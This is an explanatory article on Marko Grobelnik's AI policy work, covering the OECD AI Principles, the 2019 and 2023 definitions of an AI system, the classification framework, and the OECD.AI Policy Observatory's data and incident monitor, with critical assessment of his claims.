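# Marko Grobelnik on trustworthy AI, AI governance and the effects of AI on society

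## Who Grobelnik is and the international bodies he works through

Marko Grobelnik is a Slovenian computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence at the Jožef Stefan Institute, a large public research institute in Ljubljana. Since 2018 he has also helped international organisations define AI and keep track of it. He researches machine learning and the analysis of large text collections. A 2020 Kongres Magazine interview, *Artificial intelligence is first and foremost a big opportunity for Slovenia*, also lists network analysis, data visualisation and semantic technologies, which encode the meaning of data in a form computers can process. He co-leads the institute's AI laboratory and is chief executive of Quintelligence, a company that takes on difficult AI tasks for commercial clients.

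Grobelnik has worked most closely with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries. According to the OECD's speaker biography, *Marko Grobelnik*, he has taken part in more than 70 EU-funded research projects, and his laboratory is the core technical partner of the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, the OECD's public website of data on AI.

In September 2016 Grobelnik became Slovenia's Digital Champion, a kind of public advocate for digital technology that other European countries also have. In *New digital champion sees technology as opportunity to improve lives*, he told the Slovenian Press Agency that the job covered online participation in public life, European policy and raising awareness. He called digital technology "merely a tool" and said people had no reason to fear it. His later views were more cautious. *OECD AI Policy Framework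 & Some Thoughts on AI*, his slides for a January 2025 talk in Oslo, lists properties of AI systems that could endanger human rights.

### His roles, and which of them are current

The OECD's digital policy committee agreed in May 2018 to form an expert group on AI, known as AIGO, to work out principles that governments could sign. The OECD lists Grobelnik as Slovenia's member and as co-moderator of the subgroup on "What is AI", with Javier Juárez Mojica of Mexico's telecommunications regulator. Other members included Verity Harding of DeepMind, the privacy campaigner Marc Rotenberg, several trade unionists and Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI.

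By 2020 Grobelnik was representing Slovenia in three international bodies: the OECD's Network of Experts on AI (ONE AI), an informal advisory group that started that February; the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative that started in June; and CAHAI, a temporary committee on AI at the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg.

Some of these titles look out of date. The Digital Champion appointment was for four years, yet the OECD's biography still includes it in his job title. The Council of Europe closed CAHAI at the end of 2021 and assigned a successor, the CAI, to negotiate a treaty. Other Slovenians are now listed in the same roles. According to the OECD's *Samo Zorc*, Zorc represents Slovenia at the CAI, GPAI and the OECD's working party on AI governance (which has inherited the acronym AIGO). The OECD's *Martin Marzidovsek*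 lists Marzidovšek as a Slovenian representative at GPAI and the OECD as well. A country can send more than one person, so Grobelnik may still hold the GPAI and OECD seats, but his biography alone can't establish that he does.

His research post is better documented. In April 2026, Slovenia's register of researchers (SICRIS, *Marko Grobelnik*) listed him as an "expert or technical associate" active in a research organisation. A month earlier, the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Global Experts Gather in Paris* (2026), a notice about an AI safety conference, described him as an expert from both the institute and IRCAI.

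The International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI) works in Ljubljana under the auspices of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. UNESCO's member states backed it unanimously in November 2019, and it started work in October 2020 (GOV.SI, *IRCAI official launch as a virtual conference*, 2021). Slovenia's education minister and UNESCO's Moez Chakchouk had signed the founding agreement in March 2020 (GOV.SI, *Signing of the agreement to establish an International AI Research Centre*, 2020). Chakchouk had sat on the OECD expert group with Grobelnik, and John Shawe-Taylor, who now heads IRCAI, had also contributed to its subgroups.

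The OECD's biography describes Grobelnik as a co-founder of the centre. The formal founder is the Slovenian government, according to the Jožef Stefan Institute's *International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence under the auspices of UNESCO*, so "co-founder" presumably means that he helped set it up. Photographs in STA's *Artificial intelligence research centre kicking into action* show him among those who presented it to the press in 2020.

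Grobelnik advises on AI policy and also runs an AI company, Quintelligence, which his biographies routinely mention. But the OECD's list of the 2018–19 expert group gives only the institute as his affiliation, while it lists the members from Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI under their companies. In 2020 he also told Kongres Magazine that a Digital Champion speaks for the profession where an "extra unbiased opinion" is welcome. His commercial interest matters little when the subject is how to word a definition, but it matters more when he recommends that a government spend money on AI.

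### What these bodies can and cannot do

These organisations seek to influence governments, with varying legal force. None of them can order a company to change or withdraw an AI system.

The OECD's AI Principles are a Recommendation, one of its two main instruments. Unlike a Decision, which binds every member that does not abstain, a Recommendation has no legal force. It expresses a political commitment, and the OECD expects the countries that adhere to it to do their best to carry it out. The OECD puts pressure on them by collecting data on national policies, comparing countries and publishing reports on their progress. The text of a Recommendation can still enter law, and the OECD counts the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations among those that use its definition of an AI system in their own rules and guidance.

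The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, can draft treaties, which bind the states that ratify them once they are in force. UNESCO's General Conference can adopt recommendations, which states follow voluntarily, as they do the OECD's. IRCAI makes no rules. It is a UNESCO Category 2 centre, which means it works under UNESCO's name but is not legally part of it. IRCAI describes its purpose as coordinating, funding and speeding up uses of AI that serve the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Its six areas of work in 2026 included an AI academy, policy work and support for entrepreneurs.

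Canada and France started GPAI to bring researchers and governments together on practical projects, and Slovenia was one of its fifteen founding members. At a meeting in New Delhi in July 2024, its members merged it with the OECD's work on AI. The merged body kept the GPAI name and the expert centres in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo, and OECD staff now support it. In GOV.SI's *GPAI and OECD promote international efforts for trustworthy AI* (2024), the Slovenian government presented the merger as a way to connect policy with research and to bring countries together as equals.

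Ministers set GPAI's general direction. A plenary of members meets twice a year to endorse policy papers, approve the programme of work and decide on new members, drawing on more than 500 experts, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. The papers are not binding, but a country that wants to join must adhere to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, show that it can supply knowledgeable experts, and pay €20,000 a year. By the OECD's count, the merged partnership started with 44 member countries, and Malta and Saudi Arabia brought it to 46 in February 2026.

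### The OECD AI Principles

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) connects most of this work. The expert group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and ministers adopted the result in May 2019. The 36 countries then in the OECD signed, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, as AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported. A month later, the leaders of the G20, including those of China and Russia, welcomed a set of principles drawn from the Recommendation.

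The Recommendation has a list of defined terms, and "trustworthy AI" is not on it. The phrase gets its meaning from five principles, which the OECD asks readers to take as a whole:

- **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.** AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by extending what people can do and by reducing inequality.
- **The rule of law, human rights and democratic values.** Those who build and run AI systems should respect fairness, privacy, equality and labour rights, and should keep a capacity for human oversight.
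- **Transparency and explainability.** People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone whom its output harms should have enough information to challenge it.
- **Robustness, security and safety.** A system should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, without unreasonable risk.
- **Accountability.** Developers and operators answer for the system according to their role. They should keep its data and decisions traceable and manage risk at every stage of its life.

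Five recommendations to governments follow: invest in research, build up shared data and computing infrastructure, adapt regulation, prepare workers, and cooperate internationally.

The OECD revised the Recommendation twice, in November 2023 to update the definition of an AI system and in May 2024 to deal with generative AI and other developments. The second revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm, and it added references to misinformation and environmental sustainability. It also softened the 2019 provision on giving people plain information about the factors and logic behind a decision so that they could contest it, by adding the words "where feasible and useful". Both versions contain phrases like "appropriate to the context", which very different governments can easily agree to because it is hard to show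 that any of them has fallen short.

### His case for coordination, and a claim that does not hold

The Oslo slides are headings and diagrams, so a reader has to piece the argument together. In them, Grobelnik drew two lessons from his years of policy work at the OECD, that technology develops faster than policymakers can regulate it and that lawyers and engineers do not mean the same things by their terms. His response was a common framework made up of a definition of AI, principles, a classification of systems and a still unfinished method for assessing risk. If governments share these parts, each one doesn't have to invent its own, and a rule written in one country makes sense in another. It is easy to see why this would appeal to a Slovenian. In 2020 he told Kongres Magazine that his country hardly plays a role on a global scale, and a seat in the group that drafts the shared definition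 gives a country of two million people much more influence than it would otherwise have.

If the problem is that policy is slow, seeking agreement among dozens of governments seems an odd way to solve it. The OECD did not revise its 2019 definition of AI until November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared. But it adopted its AI Principles only eight months after the expert group first met, which is quick by diplomatic standards, partly because the Principles were not binding. Grobelnik's framework is a reasonable answer to confusion between governments that already want to regulate AI. It offers much less where a government does not want to regulate AI or a company does not want to be regulated.

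On one slide, Grobelnik called the Principles "the only politically agreed AI document so far" and gave the number of countries as 44. Both claims were wrong in January 2025.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is the clearest counterexample. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted it in November 2021, so it covers more than four times as many countries as the OECD's text, and it is also not legally binding. Many countries have since acted on it by going through UNESCO's assessment of how ready they are to apply it, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*. Grobelnik helped to set up a centre under UNESCO's auspices, so he almost certainly knew about the Recommendation.

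The second counterexample has more legal weight. In September 2024, four months before the Oslo talk, the Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature. It is the first legally binding international treaty on AI, and it is meant to keep uses of the technology consistent with democracy, human rights and the rule of law. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories, including three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The EU ratified it in May 2026, but the following month the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* still listed no date of entry into force. Grobelnik's slides also mention the EU's AI Act, which 27 governments and the European Parliament had already agreed on.

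The figure of 44 probably comes from an old slide. Forty-two countries signed in 2019, and the OECD counted 47 adherents, including the EU, when it revised the text in May 2024, so 44 would have been correct at some point in between. The slide that sets out the Principles also has the 2019 wording, which the OECD had replaced eight months earlier. GPAI had 44 members in January 2025, though, so he may have mixed up the two. There are now at least 48 adherents. The OECD has 38 members, and Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025 as one of ten adherents from outside the OECD, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025). The OECD's overview page still gives 47.

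More narrowly, the Principles were the first standard on AI that governments agreed among themselves. The United States also supported them from the start, whereas it was not a member of UNESCO in 2021.

### How good the record is

The sources for Grobelnik's views are uneven. The Oslo slides are his own words and the OECD's texts are official, so both are first-hand. But the slides are terse, and as the figure of 44 shows, a slide from 2025 may reflect what he thought, or what was true, some years earlier. The OECD's texts record what governments adopted after many people had worked on the draft, so it is usually impossible to tell what Grobelnik contributed to any given sentence.

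The sources for 2025 and 2026 are worse. He spoke mostly to Slovene media, and many of those interviews are available in English only as single-paragraph summaries by the Jožef Stefan Institute's AI laboratory, which he co-leads. The summaries are flattering (he is "a global expert", his role at a conference is "pivotal") and quote only a few translated words at a time. They also mix his views with other people's. In the paragraph on the 2026 Paris conference, for example, Grobelnik stresses real-time monitoring and the strategic risks of generative AI, while the call for international "red lines" comes from the conference. He may well agree with that call, but the summary doesn't show that he made it.

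## The OECD definition of an AI system and the gap between law and engineering

Grobelnik's best-documented policy work concerns the OECD's definition of an AI system. He helped prepare the 2019 version as co-moderator of the OECD's "What is AI" subgroup. With Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University and Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, he then co-chaired the working group that built a classification of AI systems on that definition. The OECD's *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022) names all three chairs among the people who researched and drafted its key sections, which is better evidence of his contribution than committee membership alone. But more than 60 experts took part, so nobody can attribute a particular sentence to him.

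His part in the 2023 revision is harder to establish. The website The Living Library credits the OECD's post about it to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook. The Digital Government Hub lists the same post (OECD, 2023) under Karine Perset, an OECD official. Each listing omits the person named in the other, so neither can be complete, and they don't show whether Grobelnik contributed.

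### From the 2019 definition to the 2023 one

The drafters decided from the outset to define an "AI system" rather than "AI". According to OECD's *What is AI?*, a system is more tangible and easier for policymakers to act on. They also did not draw a sharp boundary, because they saw a continuum of features with "no clear red line". Their example is software that reads printed text from images. People once considered it AI and mostly no longer do, although it still uses textbook AI methods. Under Rich and Knight's 1991 definition, one of the older ones that Grobelnik collected for his Oslo slides, AI is the study of how to make computers do things that people currently do better, so a task stops being AI once a computer does it well.

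In 2023 the OECD countries changed nearly every clause, and the OECD gave a reason for each change:

| Clause | 2019 | 2023 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Some systems acquire objectives that nobody programmed directly |
| Operation | the system "can" make outputs | it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Input, including rules and data, plays an important role |
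| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | the same, plus "content" | The definition should clearly include generative AI |
| Environment | "real or virtual" | "physical or virtual" | Virtual environments are real too |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems keep changing after release, and the old wording could suggest that one system's autonomy rises and falls |

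The most important deletion is "human-defined". A self-driving system may follow traffic rules without representing their purpose, which is to protect lives. A language model like ChatGPT learns objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from people's ratings of its answers, and its engineers may not know what objectives the text contains. The OECD published an explanatory memorandum (2024) with the new definition. According to extracts from it in *What is AI?*, every system's objectives can still be traced back to a person who started its development, although some systems develop sub-objectives or set objectives for other systems.

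"Adaptiveness" matters to regulators because the results of a safety test at release may not be valid a month later if the system continues to learn. The developer would need assurance about every future version under any data the system might receive, which is much harder than testing a fixed system. The OECD suggests automated tests during adaptation as a partial remedy.

### Who uses the wording, and whether it is too broad

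*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It found that most official definitions derive from the OECD's, which draws heavily on the textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig. The EU's AI Act is the most important law with a definition derived from the OECD's. The OECD also revised its own text partly to align it with the Act, which was still in draft.

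The EU AI Act's definition doesn't match the OECD's exactly. The Act keeps "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which the OECD had removed because it could be misread, and adds that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so one participant in *Is the definition of "AI system" by the OECD too broad?*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, seems wrong to conclude from this wording that the Act exempts rule-based systems that never adapt.

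Grobelnik lists the AI Act, the G7, the Council of Europe and the US standards institute NIST as adopters of the 2023 wording. This is at least imprecise for NIST. As Sun and colleagues note, its voluntary AI risk management framework cites the OECD's 2019 text and an ISO standard as its sources.

Critics usually complain that the definition is too broad. *How VADER is your AI?* (2024) argues that some regulatory definitions fail to separate AI from other software and even include work from mathematics and statistics. A participant on the Open Source Initiative's forum imagined two spam filters that do roughly the same job, one with machine learning and one without, and asked why the conventional one should need a new definition of "open source" if both are AI systems. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* raises the opposite concern, that "machine-based" may be too narrow because it leaves out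 the people who label the data.

The OECD replies that it meant the definition to be inclusive. Simple systems can still do harm, although they are usually easier to check, and whoever applies the definition can add criteria to narrow it. A system that doesn't learn also need not be trivial. Engineers gave the chess computer Deep Blue the rules of the game, but it found its good moves largely by searching through future positions. This is a fair defence of a non-binding text, but a statute's definition determines who has legal duties, so the statute itself has to do the narrowing somewhere. The AI Act does this by sorting systems into levels of risk, so a spam filter can count as an AI system without having to meet the requirements for a system that screens job applicants.

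### The diagram in the Oslo slides

The 2019 definition on Grobelnik's slides is longer than the one governments adopted. It includes three steps from the expert group's paper: the system perceives an environment, abstracts its perceptions into a model, and uses the model to work out options. His diagram, "Anatomy of the AI System definition", expands these steps. The diagram is easier to follow with an example in mind, such as a bank's credit-scoring system.

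It starts with the environment, which is whatever the system observes and affects. Grobelnik points out that an environment can change even when the system does nothing, and that real environments, unlike a chessboard, are usually too complex to observe in full. For the bank, the environment is its applicants and their finances. Sensors turn part of this into raw data. A sensor can be automatic, such as a feed of loan payments, or human, such as a clerk who fills in a form.

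A model-building algorithm, such as machine learning, then produces a model from structured data, a history of past cases, an objective and a measure of performance. The model may be a set of rules or a mathematical function, and people may or may not be able to interpret it. A separate interpretation algorithm applies the model to a new applicant and produces a recommendation, here a credit score. Actuators, which can also be machines or people, turn the recommendation into action. For example, a bank employee who refuses a loan because of a low score is an actuator.

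The objective appears twice in the diagram, once for building the model and once for interpreting it, and the two can differ. A bank might train a model to predict missed payments and later use it to set interest rates, even though nobody tested it for that purpose.

Sun and colleagues find it awkward to treat people as actuators. In the OECD's 2019 account, every AI system has sensors, operational logic and actuators, so the scoring software is an AI system only in combination with the bank's staff, which is not how most people use the term. They also criticise later OECD diagrams for blurring the line between a model and a system. The 2022 framework used "AI model" to mean the model together with the logic around it, and the 2024 memorandum broadened the term further. Grobelnik's diagram still separates the model from the algorithms that build and interpret it.

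The distinction has legal consequences, because the AI Act gives model providers and system providers different duties. In the Chinese AlienChat case, a court convicted a chat application's developers of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components they had built around the model had led it to produce that material.

On another version of the diagram, Grobelnik marks three kinds of bias: perception, technical and activation. Going by the names, the first enters through the sensors, the second arises in the model and its algorithms, and the third appears when someone acts on the output. At the bank, these could be records that omit people who have never borrowed, a model that fits the largest group of customers best, and staff who overrule low scores only for customers they like. Each would need its own repair, and retraining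 the model would fix only the second.

He also connects the diagram to principles such as transparency, robustness, human-centred values and accountability. Transparency applies most directly to the model, since the diagram distinguishes models that people can interpret from those they can't. Robustness depends on the whole chain from sensor to actuator. Accountability concerns the people who build and run the system, so it doesn't belong in any of the diagram's boxes.

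### Credit scoring and GPT-3 in the OECD classification

The OECD's classification framework describes an AI system along five dimensions: people and planet, economic context, data and input, the AI model, and task and output. A draft that Grobelnik helped present had four, according to the OECD's description of the session. The framework is a long questionnaire, and two British health bodies have adapted it to help decide which technologies to assess.

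Grobelnik answers the questions for credit scoring as follows. The user is a bank employee, an "amateur" in the OECD's terms, which means someone without training in the system. The applicants don't use the system but are affected by it, and they cannot opt out. The system can affect human rights, and it serves a critical function because people need financial services to take part in ordinary life. It uses both public and proprietary data, much of it traceable to individuals. The model learns from data, with some human knowledge added, and can change during operation. Its task is forecasting. It has medium autonomy, with a human "on the loop" who watches and can step in but doesn't approve each decision.

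Each answer gives a regulator something specific to consider. If a system uses personal data, privacy law is relevant, and a model that changes needs repeated testing. Applicants cannot opt out, so their ability to challenge a score matters more. But the framework doesn't combine the answers into a level of risk. The OECD left that to its separate risk-assessment method, which was still unfinished at the time of the Oslo talk.

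His second example is GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He cautions that nearly all the answers depend on the application, which might be medical advice, content filtering or creative writing. He still answers that the users are mostly amateurs, the system serves no critical function, the data is largely public, and autonomy is low because a person has to do something with the text. He also writes that the model evolves during operation, which is doubtful because the parameters of such models usually stay fixed after release.

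"Low autonomy" was reasonable for a program that only produced text, but the general-purpose agents of 2026 can run code and carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. If a company connects one to a hospital's records, "no critical function" is wrong as well. A firm might use the same agent to sort its post and to reject job applicants, so classifying the underlying model once gives a regulator little information. It would make more sense to classify each deployment, including what the agent can access, what it can change and when it must wait for approval.

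The OECD foresaw part of this difficulty. It proposed identifying a general system by a combination of three criteria: the scale of its data, how its developers build and maintain the model, and whether it combines several tasks. But according to the framework, objective and consistent information on all three may be hard to find. Regulators would therefore depend on developers for the information they need most.

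### Normative and technical indicators

Grobelnik's lesson that lawyers and engineers use different vocabularies has some independent support. Sun and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison by Krafft and colleagues, who found that AI researchers define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers compare it with human thinking and behaviour.

Grobelnik describes the gap as one between normative and technical indicators. A normative indicator is a requirement in legal or ethical language, such as fairness, while a technical indicator is something an engineer can measure in a working system, such as an error rate. His slide puts normative indicators at the top, technical indicators at the bottom, and a method for connecting them in between.

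The following example is not Grobelnik's, and its figures are invented. Suppose a law requires credit scoring to be fair to two groups, each with 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 in group A and 500 in group B would repay a loan. The system makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups, rejecting 10% of those who would repay and approving 10% of those who wouldn't. It approves 740 people in group A (720 who would repay and 20 who wouldn't) and 500 in group B (450 and 50).

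An engineer would find no difference between the two groups' error rates, but would find approval rates of 74% and 50%. To approve 74% of group B, the bank would have to lend to at least 240 people who won't repay, even if it approved everyone who would. The word "fair" doesn't specify which measure to use. The choice determines who gets loans and who bears the losses, and if lawmakers don't make it, whoever designs the test will. Even the error rates are hard to establish in practice, because a bank doesn't learn whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

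Technical indicators also date quickly, so Grobelnik's lesson about slow regulation applies to them. He says that computers become about four times faster every year. Over ten years that compounds to roughly a million, a figure that also appears on his slides in a 2024 quotation from Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. But Huang was talking about processing language models and included better algorithms and software as well as chips. By Huang's account, Moore's law (the long-running trend in chip performance) gave at best a hundredfold gain in a decade, or about 1.6 times a year. Grobelnik's figure is therefore too high for hardware alone. His GPT-3 example supports the lesson better, since agents have made its answer on autonomy obsolete within a few years.

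### Properties that could endanger human rights

Grobelnik names six basic properties of AI systems that could endanger human rights:

- Scale: systems can draw on data the size of all human digital content, and networks of agents can become too complex for people to manage.
- Opacity: the internal representations suit the machine, and people get no explanation that would help them correct it.
- Speed: systems react faster than people can.
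- Autonomous decisions: people are out of the loop, which he attributes to a mismatch between human and machine values.
- Unclear accountability: the chain of people and companies behind a system is long.
- Weak robustness: systems make mistakes, and stable results are hard to guarantee.

A system usually acts alone because someone delegated the task to it, which is also how the OECD describes autonomy. Grobelnik's explanation of autonomous decisions seems to have the cause backwards, since a mismatch in values makes the delegation dangerous but doesn't cause it.

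The slide doesn't connect each property to a particular right. Opacity is easy to connect to one, because an applicant who can't find out why a bank refused a loan has little basis for contesting the refusal. Speed hardly matters in that case, but it would matter a great deal in a system that people might need to stop quickly. Accountability is the hardest of the six to turn into a technical indicator because it depends on contracts and company structures, which software tests can't reveal.

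## The OECD.AI Policy Observatory and policy based on data

Governments can use the OECD.AI Policy Observatory to look up each other's AI policies and see charts of AI research, investment, jobs, software and news. The OECD wants countries to use it to compare their policies and monitor progress. In his Oslo slides, Grobelnik described more ambitious aims for the platform, which were to help people understand how AI evolves, detect important innovations early and predict "the next big thing". He also called the platform a digital twin of the AI ecosystem, meaning a model, built from data, that changes as the ecosystem does.

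Grobelnik's laboratory, the Observatory's core technical partner, built the charts and supplies their live figures. According to OECD's *Partners*, it draws on data from Event Registry, Microsoft, Elsevier, GitHub and LinkedIn, and the European Commission contributes to the collection of national policies.

### From academic paper to government policy

Grobelnik organises the data around what he calls the journey of an innovation, each stage of which leaves records that a computer can count. An idea appears in an academic paper, and researchers and programmers start projects around it. Someone patents it, founders set up companies, investors fund them and the companies hire. Universities add courses, the media take an interest, incidents expose weaknesses, and governments respond with policies.

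The table compares the sources and figures on his January 2025 slides with those the OECD gives now for its live charts and databases.

| Stage | January 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Microsoft Academic Graph/OpenAlex and Scopus: about 200 million items, plus a million a month | OpenAlex and Scopus |
| Projects | Public grant databases (over 100,000 projects) and GitHub (about 30 million code repositories) | GitHub |
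| Patents | Microsoft Academic Graph | None listed |
| Companies | Orbis, Dun & Bradstreet | None listed |
| Investment | Preqin: over 20,000 investments | Preqin |
| Jobs | LinkedIn for workers' skills, Adzuna for vacancies | LinkedIn |
| Education | Studyportals: about 3,000 universities, English courses only | Studyportals |
| Media | Event Registry: a million news items a day | Event Registry: over 150,000 articles a day |
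| Incidents | Over 1,000, in a database under construction | About 19,500 incidents and hazards |
| Policy | About 1,000 documents | Initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations |

The incident figure on the slides was already out of date. In *Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence* ("The occurrence of incidents in the use of AI"), Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues (2024) had counted 12,883 incidents and hazards by the end of August 2024.

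The drop in news items is probably only apparent. When the OECD launched its incident monitor, it cited 150,000 news sources and over a million stories a day. An older note, the OECD's *Event Registry data*, gives 150,000 English-language articles a day, so the million may cover all languages.

The OECD has also added sources that Grobelnik's slides didn't have, such as OpenRouter for how much people use each AI model and Hugging Face for published models and datasets. But the live list doesn't include patents, companies or vacancies, so nobody could now follow an idea along his whole route using only the live charts.

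### The TensorFlow example

Grobelnik's main example is TensorFlow, a software library for machine learning that Google released to the public in 2015. On his chart, media attention came first, followed by software projects, academic papers, patents and jobs. He calls this "cascading influence" and describes it in causal terms, saying that the media coverage triggers projects, which result in papers.

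In the student thesis *Tracking innovations and technologies in artificial intelligence*, Massri (2021) explains how to make such a chart. Grobelnik was the working mentor, and the OECD supported the work. Massri's software takes phrases of up to three words from the titles and abstracts of AI papers and keeps those that have a Wikipedia page and are not too rare, leaving 176,832 concepts. For each month, it counts the papers, patents, news articles, code repositories and job advertisements that mention a concept, and divides each count by the total number of documents in that source. It then rescales every line so its highest point is 100.

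The rescaling makes it easy to compare when the lines rise and fall, but it removes the absolute counts. A score of 100 might stand for thousands of papers or a few dozen patents.

Massri explains the unusual order by saying that Google developed TensorFlow in-house and then released it with a lot of publicity, so its first public trace was a news story. Programmers copied the code, researchers used it in experiments, and patents for systems built with it came later. Algorithms such as recurrent neural networks followed the order in Grobelnik's story, starting with papers and ending with jobs.

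A chart like this can show roughly what stage a technology has reached and whether interest in it is growing faster than interest in a rival. In 2021 TensorFlow still appeared in more papers than PyTorch, a competing library from Facebook, but PyTorch was rising faster and later overtook it, as Massri had expected.

The chart can't show that the news coverage caused the projects. Google's decision to give away a good library could have caused both, and engineers might have downloaded it even if no newspaper had mentioned it. To isolate the effect of publicity, someone would have to compare TensorFlow with libraries of similar quality that got little news coverage.

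Some of the order also comes from the data. Massri's job advertisements begin in 2017, more than a year after TensorFlow's release, so jobs could not have come first in the data even if employers had advertised earlier. The OECD warns that patent offices generally publish an application 18 months after the first filing. A patent can therefore appear after a paper even if it was filed before the paper came out. The software dates a code repository by its creation, even if the owner rewrites the description years later. This gave recurrent neural networks a false peak on GitHub in 2009.

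### Whether the important ideas are already public

Grobelnik says the basic premise of the Observatory's approach is that the innovations that will affect our lives in the next five to ten years are "already invented and published".

This view has some support. Massri's charts trace recurrent neural networks back to the late 1980s, long before there was enough data and computing power to make them useful. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* credits large technology companies with much of the recent progress in AI but traces many of the underlying ideas to academia and public research. TensorFlow is a poor example, since Google was using it before the public knew about it.

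The premise has held up less well since the Oslo talk. Grobelnik correctly expected "reasoning", where a model does more computation on a problem before it answers, to be the main topic of 2025. But OpenAI had released its first reasoning model four months before the talk without publishing how it trained it. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for a comparable model five days after the talk. Although reinforcement learning, the general idea behind both, was decades old, a policymaker who searched the literature on the day of the talk would not have found OpenAI's training method.

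Five to ten years is also a long time at the current pace. On 1 December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* carried a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 models had broken into a simulated company network in a British test without human help. Anyone using the premise to plan in January 2025 would have needed to know that such systems were less than two years away, but a count of papers doesn't show when systems will arrive.

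The premise is probably true of broad ideas, partly because almost every invention has some published ancestor. It is much less useful for prediction, because about a million new papers are published each month and companies often withhold the details that turn an idea into a working product. OpenRouter and Hugging Face help with models that people can already use, but not with those a laboratory runs only internally. Massri acknowledges this limit in the thesis, which describes the tool as exploratory and leaves prediction to future work that would first need a clear definition of an "emerging" technology.

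### Jobs and skills

The OECD presents its jobs data as timely information for policy, and most of it comes from what people write on their LinkedIn profiles. For each occupation, analysts find the 50 most characteristic skills and count how many belong to LinkedIn's AI group. If four of the 50 for engineers are AI skills, the rate is 8%. The group has included "data structures", a basic subject in any computing degree, so the measure probably counts some ordinary programmers as AI talent.

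The OECD pooled five years of LinkedIn data from 19 countries and found that people who move into AI occupations come from both AI and non-AI backgrounds. This finding gives governments some reason to pay for mid-career retraining as well as AI degrees, but it doesn't show which training worked, and pooling can hide large differences between countries.

According to the OECD's *LinkedIn data*, a country normally qualifies for inclusion only if LinkedIn covers at least 40% of its workforce. The OECD made an exception for India because of its economic importance, and warns readers to interpret India's figures with this in mind.

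The Observatory used to process about 125,000 vacancies a week from the job site Adzuna to track employers' demand for skills. OECD's *Adzuna data* lists 16 countries, not including Slovenia. Vacancies also show only the demand that employers have yet to meet, since a firm that retrains its own staff may never advertise. Now that Adzuna is gone from the list, the live charts cover the skills employers want much less well than the skills workers claim to have. A separate OECD study of 14 countries found that AI jobs were growing fast but made up less than 1% of online vacancies.

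### Incidents counted from the news

Grobelnik makes his clearest case for data-driven policy in the 2024 paper on incidents. He and his colleagues argue that lawmakers need evidence of what has gone wrong with AI in practice, and that developers can learn from earlier failures. They consider automatic collection an advantage over databases that people edit by hand. Their case is sensible, and using this evidence is better than basing rules on a handful of famous scandals. But they don't name a law that any government changed because of the data.

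The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The harm can be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor currently works. Event Registry, a news-monitoring company, groups articles about the same event, and about 1,000 of these events each day concern AI. A small OpenAI model removes events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then label the individual articles, and the event gets the most common label. Another model writes a summary, fills in details such as the country and type of harm, and looks for duplicates. The overview gives the number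 of incidents and hazards as around 10 a day in one passage and 30 in another.

Before November 2024, the monitor used smaller models trained for the task. In tests, they identified the type of harm correctly only 57% of the time. The OECD is relabelling the older entries with the new method, but its description of that method includes no comparable error rates.

The most useful finding so far comes from *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk by the monitor's developers, which reported that the number of incidents was rising but had stayed stable relative to all AI events in the news. By December 2026 the monitor's front page said that incidents had fallen as a share of AI news. A government that looked only at the rising total could mistake growing press interest in AI for growing danger. The share can also mislead, because more stories about AI companies' stock prices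 would lower it without making anyone safer. A real accident rate would divide incidents by how much people use AI.

The software can apply the definitions loosely. On 1 December 2026 the hazards included a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit, and a former OpenAI researcher's warning that AI could make asset prices collapse. The software counted the British test of GPT-6 as an incident, although the network was simulated. That entry also covered cyberattacks on the Canadian government, which had their own entry that day. When Grobelnik and colleagues searched for Slovenia, one of the only two results was about Microsoft's carbon emissions. It appeared because an article had said that the company used more electricity than Slovenia.

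Such errors may have little effect on a worldwide trend, but they are a serious problem for a small country that wants to know what is happening at home.

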